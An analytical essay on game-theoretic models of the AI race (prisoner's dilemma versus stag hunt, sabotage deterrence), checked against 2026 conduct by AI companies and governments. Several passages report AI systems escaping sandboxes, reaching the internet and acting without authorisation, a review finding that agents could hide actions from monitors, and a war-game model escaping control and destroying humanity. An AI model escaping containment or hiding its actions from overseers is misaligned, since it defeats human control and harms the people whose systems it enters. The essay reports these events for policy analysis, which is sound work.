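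Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replaced the single decision with a continuous one. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate slower than full-speed development. The firms face no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

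The result depends on the size of that risk. When it is low, racing is an equilibrium, but firms that start level cannot sustain joint restraint in equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing (keeping development in step with safety) are possible. When it is high, only pacing is possible, because a firm that is ahead would rather stop and wait than increase the danger.

Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both race, and that safety research advances half as fast as the racing firms. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year. Both are better off doing so if racing would be equivalent to a constant risk of disaster of more than 5 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster. Firms that also cared about the other people who would suffer would slow down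 more readily.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm can develop a system for some time before its rival finds out, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues had found secrecy helpful, but in a model where teams could not respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can respond, and the prospect of a response helps keep each firm from cheating. This assumption seems more realistic, since a company can change its plans when it learns what a competitor has built.

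### Threats of sabotage

A state might also try to hold its rival back by force. Root (2026) modelled the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which RAND published in June, and cited the use of game theory in the early years of nuclear weapons as a precedent. Schelling and Wohlstetter firmly denied that game theory had guided their work, which weakens the precedent.

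Root's first game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. He then added repeated play, possible preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and each addition made the rivalry less stable. Cooperation became possible when he included risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

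Sabotage uses up resources, so it can be a dominant strategy only if a government gains something from its rival's losses. Suppose each economy will grow by 10 if left alone, and sabotage reduces the attacker's growth by 1 and the victim's by 4. A government that cared only about its own growth would never attack. But if it counts every point of the rival's growth as half a point lost, peace is worth 5, attacking alone 6, mutual sabotage 2.5 and being the only victim 1.5. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome therefore depends on how much each government cares about being ahead, a political fact that the analyst has to assume.

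In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that the threat of sabotage could create stability. They called their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and modelled it on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No state would make an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

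*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims in the proposal. The descriptive claim is that China would sabotage an American project to avoid losing its own power, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for the two countries to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, so people should try to strengthen that threat. Someone could accept the descriptive claim and still think a world of constant threats is a bad goal.

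The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while a rival has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds, when its purpose and progress are still uncertain. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the project gave its owner dominance. Sabotage would stop the project 80 per cent of the time, but would carry a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 300. The rival should then sabotage the project only if it puts the chance of dominance above 37.5 per cent. At 40 per cent it would go ahead, even though it thought the project would probably not lead to dominance. If the chance of war were 25 per cent, the threshold would rise to 94 per cent, and the threat of sabotage would deter very little.

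RAND's analysts in the 1950s had sought stability by protecting bombers. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), data centres have to stay vulnerable, because a state that hid or hardened its own could ignore the threat of sabotage. Each government would then have a reason to sabotage its rival's data centres early, before the rival's defences improved.

RAND's researchers have offered alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. This is close to Wohlstetter's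 advice on bombers, since a country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic at the first sign of one.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks by contrast that faster development might improve stability. In her view, the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another. She and the advocates of restraint disagree partly about how dangerous AGI itself would be if it came quickly.

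### The number that decides the game

In an illustrative payoff table, the disagreement depends on one number, q, the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe. A catastrophe is worth −20 to everyone. If none occurs, a state that races alone gets 10 and the one that holds back gets −2, while two racing states get 4 each. If both hold back, each gets 6.

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
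|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −2 − 18q |
| Race | 10 − 30q | 4 − 24q |

For any q below 1, racing is the better reply to a rival that races. It is also the better reply to restraint when 10 − 30q is greater than 6, which is true when q is below about 13 per cent. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. When q is higher, restraint is the better reply to restraint, and the game is a stag hunt. The last column of the next table shows how sure a state must be of its rival's restraint before it should hold back too.

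| q | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back against a racer | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 8.5 | 2.8 | −2.9 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 6 | 7 | 1.6 | −3.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | −0.8 | −5.6 | Stag hunt | 71% |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | −3.2 | −7.4 | Stag hunt | 46% |
| 50% | 6 | −5 | −8 | −11 | Stag hunt | 21% |

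A government that believes q is 10 per cent would therefore need an agreement with penalties, while one that believes q is 30 per cent mainly needs good evidence of what its rival is doing.

In this table, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, though people who call it one often stress how terrible losing would be. Even if losing were as bad as a catastrophe, the dividing line would stay at 13 per cent, because a state choosing between mutual restraint and racing alone isn't comparing either with defeat. A loss that bad would make cooperation harder, though, by raising the trust needed at a q of 20 per cent from 71 to 86 per cent.

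Changing the value of a catastrophe from −20 to −100 lowers the line to 3.6 per cent. If mutual restraint is worth nothing and winning is worth W, the line is at W ÷ (W + L), where L is the loss in a catastrophe. A technical expert has no special authority over these values. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good would put the line at 10 per cent, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would put it at 1 per cent.

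Tan collected some published figures for the chance of a catastrophe from AI. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had each said about 20 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction. The median respondent in a large survey of AI researchers gave 5 per cent for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, and none is an estimate of exactly q, the risk if states race. If they are used as values of q in the table, the survey's figure makes the race a prisoner's dilemma and Amodei's makes it a stag hunt.

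The two governments may also disagree about q, and one confident government can be enough to start a race. If one believes that q is 5 per cent, it will race whatever the other does. The other may believe that q is 20 per cent and much prefer mutual restraint, but if the first races, it gets −0.8 by racing and −5.6 by holding back, so it races too.

A game theorist can calculate that 13 per cent is the dividing line, but cannot find out whether the true figure is 5 or 20. Finding that out requires evidence about whether developers can control the systems they build and whether their tests would reveal a dangerous failure in time. Wohlstetter and Rathjens were in a similar position over Safeguard, since only tests of the Soviet missiles could have settled their disagreement.

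AI researchers have a harder job than the experts on missile accuracy did, because q depends partly on how the race goes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer safety precautions as competition increases. An engineer's estimate of the risk for a developer that takes its time may therefore be far too low for the same developer when a rival is close behind.

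## AI race models compared with what companies and governments have done

Nobody knows the true risk of an AI catastrophe, but the models also predict behaviour, which can be roughly checked against what companies and governments had done by early December 2026. The existence of a race proves little about which game is being played, because a government that expects its rival to race will also race in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. In a deadlock, each side would rather have both race than have both hold back.

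| Game | One side's outcomes, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone; both hold back; both race; hold back alone |
| Stag hunt | Both hold back; race alone; both race; hold back alone |
| Deadlock | Race alone; both race; both hold back; hold back alone |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, a player's worst outcome is to hold back alone, so none of these games predicts that a player will slow down while its rivals carry on. Both sides could gain from an agreement to hold back in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but in deadlock neither would want one.

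### Conduct that fits a race

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but also with a stag hunt in which Anthropic had stopped trusting the others to cooperate. Anthropic may also have decided that the old rule was badly designed, since it is hard to say in advance which safeguards will be adequate.

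In essays that RAND published with Perry World House in September 2025, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if others did. He also found that companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but Brundage argued that they could not explain all of it, because companies were not fixing more of the known faults before release.

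President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government in a prisoner's dilemma could take this stance, but Trump also called the technology "almost completely good", which sounds more like deadlock. If he meant it, better inspections would not change his mind, because he would not want the treaty they were meant to enforce. However, leaders sometimes refuse in public what they would accept in a negotiation.

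### Companies that slowed down

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out, repaired the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

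Anthropic went further in one respect, because it slowed down without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model, the most expensive stage, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

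These pauses are hard to reconcile with any of the three games, but they were short. A company that is six months ahead and pauses while its rivals keep working loses about 6 per cent of its lead in 11 days and 23 per cent in six weeks. It can lose that much and still expect to win. Anthropic's delay is also consistent with its February policy, if the company believed its lead was large enough.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the RAND model of two countries, acceleration harms both sides equally. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers bears much of the harm itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it would have reason to pause whatever its rivals did.

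Employees may have mattered too. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers cannot ignore them. Race models usually leave out this pressure because they treat each company as a single player.

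### Calls for limits on everyone

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

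A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want a law that bound everyone, so these statements are consistent with that model. The demand for such a law could also come from a stag hunt with several hunters, because each has to rely on all the others. If five companies are each independently 90 per cent likely to keep their word, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, offered a less flattering explanation, "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. Audits costing 100 million dollars a year would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns 200 million. An established company could therefore ask for the same audits even if it saw no danger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar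 case and adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, a billion dollars over five years.

This explanation is less convincing for the other proposals, because a limit on capability or a compulsory wait between models mainly restricts the companies with the most advanced models and gives the others time to catch up.

In most race models, the only risk of cooperating comes from the other players, but a court could also punish the companies for it. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, at their subscribers' expense.

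### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which mention exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and set no limit on the pace of development. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A 2024 agreement between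 President Biden and Xi had covered only the control of nuclear weapons.

None of this requires either country to slow down. Two governments can race and still want to avoid a war over a misunderstood accident, much as Schelling argued that enemies could cooperate against surprise attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. The dialogue may also have been an easy success to announce at a summit where harder disputes remained. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists advanced chips and export controls among those disputes.

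Shared testing methods would be more informative than the hotline, because each side would be helping to make its rival's systems safer. That would be foolish in a strict contest, since safer systems are also more useful, but it makes sense if each government fears an accident in the other country.

### A race in Paris

Role-play exercises give researchers another way to watch people compete over AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Teams, including one for the United States, divided limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safe. A technology tree showed which advances could lead to others, and a moderator ruled on the consequences.

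The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator responded by raising the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced chips. Research breakthroughs brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn, and one eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. In the moderator's account, the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

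The players chose to neglect safety, but the designers decided what would happen if they did. The designers believe that very powerful AI will probably arrive soon and be dangerous, and they wrote the rules accordingly. With a slower technology tree, the same choices might have led only to some bad products. RAND's two Cold War Games had shown in the 1950s how much a game's design affects its ending. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, had an aim better suited to a lesson than to an experiment. He said he wanted players to leave with a more visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

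One session is also weak evidence of how often people would behave this way. Anthropic moved engineers to safety work, which was more cautious than anything the Paris players did that turn, though real incidents had frightened the industry by then.

The White House began holding its own exercises in 2022. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials from several departments met in the Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. The results are classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with those of the Paris game.

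### What strategists find different about AI

Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection disagreed about how far nuclear strategy applies to AI. Fearon argued that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability because retaliation is so hard to escape. A country would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of them in flight. Even if AGI gave it a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 hidden launchers, and each attempt was independent, its chance of destroying them all would be about 13 per cent. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the victim could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

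Fearon drew the same conclusion about wealth. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. A country that grew very rich through AGI would face the same danger in invading a nuclear-armed rival. This argument undermines models in which the winner takes everything, though not those in which an unsafe system ruins both sides.

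RAND's Karl Mueller replied in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects AGI to disarm it may still attack its rival's data centres. He sorted the possible remedies into protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate and offering rewards for restraint. Threatening to retaliate works less well here than against a nuclear attack, because the victim may not know who sabotaged a computer system or killed a researcher.

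Mueller also suggested that China might not be trying to come first. Its leaders could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, copy the results and hope to put them to better use. In RAND's two-country model, such a country would gain very little by accelerating.

AI companies have no close equivalent in the history of nuclear weapons. American firms built bombers and missiles, but the government owned the weapons and decided what to threaten with them. AI companies decide for themselves what to train and when to release it. A model that treats the United States as a single player cannot represent companies that ask for limits and a president who refuses them. Mueller noted that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American company, which would make a promise from the president less reassuring.

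AI capabilities are also harder to observe than nuclear ones. Satellites could eventually count Soviet missile launchers. They can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing or how efficient its software is. Brundage was still hopeful about inspection because inspectors could track the most advanced chips, which only a few firms make. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe thought inspections would reveal too many secrets and proposed a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems visibly different from civilian ones.

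The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that the danger may come from the AI system itself as well as from a rival. A bomb can explode by accident, but it cannot try to get around its safeguards. In OpenAI's security tests, agents instructed to break out found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Brundage included loss of control among the crises he expected, and he doubted that threats would restrain an AI system as they restrain people. Fearon wrote that he had no "considered views" on AI that acts for itself, and Mueller set aside the possibility that it might start a war. Their essays are therefore much more useful on how governments would treat one another than on the problem that led OpenAI to stop training.

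### Mistaken races

In *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge University, used the examples of Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg to question whether people can tell that they are in a race. Szilard helped to start the American bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but in 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale attempt. Ellsberg worked at RAND when its staff feared a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, but the United States turned out to be ahead. Both men were clever and well placed, but secrecy kept them from discovering their mistake in time.

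Projects can also continue after the fear that started them has gone. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but most of his colleagues stayed. Race models always assume a real rival, so they don't cover a country that keeps racing without one.

Belfield's examples justify checking whether a rival is really racing, but they do not show how often such fears are wrong, because he chose two cases that ended in error. The Soviet bomb programme was real, and American forecasters later underestimated Soviet missiles for years. Szilard's fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had discovered fission and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster. American AI companies are clearly competing with one another, so Belfield's warning applies better to the claim that China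 is racing to build superintelligence, which Mueller also treated as uncertain.

### Who has authority on AI danger

Computer scientists are now in much the same position as the physicists of 1945. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of the technology he had helped create. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, chairs an international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned. Like the physicists, they have no special training in how governments behave.

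Computer scientists have a better claim to keep their authority than the physicists had. By the early 1950s physicists broadly agreed on what a bomb would do, so the main unanswered questions were about deterrence and bargaining, which the strategists could claim as their field. With AI, the central question is still whether developers can control the systems they build, which is largely a technical question. But computer scientists disagree on the answer. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears of extinction as exaggerated. Even when Bethe and Teller quarrelled over the test ban, they accepted the same technical result.

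RAND's strategists gained much of their standing in the 1950s from access to the Air Force's data on bases, warning and fuel. The nearest equivalent today is access to AI companies' internal systems. In October 2026 two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that their pilot review of OpenAI had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The review is closer to RAND's air-base study than the two-country game models are, because it identified specific, repairable weaknesses.

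RAND is again publishing game models, but with different backers. Donors to its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both long-time funders of work on AI risk. RAND says donors do not influence its findings. The Air Force gave early RAND a reason to keep its criticism private, and the new donors want people to take AI risk seriously, so readers have reason to check the assumptions in RAND's work from both periods.

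The executives who now call for limits have a conflict of interest that Oppenheimer did not have, since they sell the technology they warn about. Anthropic's second call for limits came 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion. The executives also know more about their own models than anyone outside their companies does.

Neither the scientists nor RAND has yet found a senior official to champion their ideas, as Robert McNamara did for RAND's strategists when he was defense secretary. According to TIME, the Trump administration recruited many of its technology officials from a circle of venture capitalists who were sceptical of existential risk. Dean Ball, who worked on its AI plan until August 2025, said that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion "overblown and unlikely to happen".
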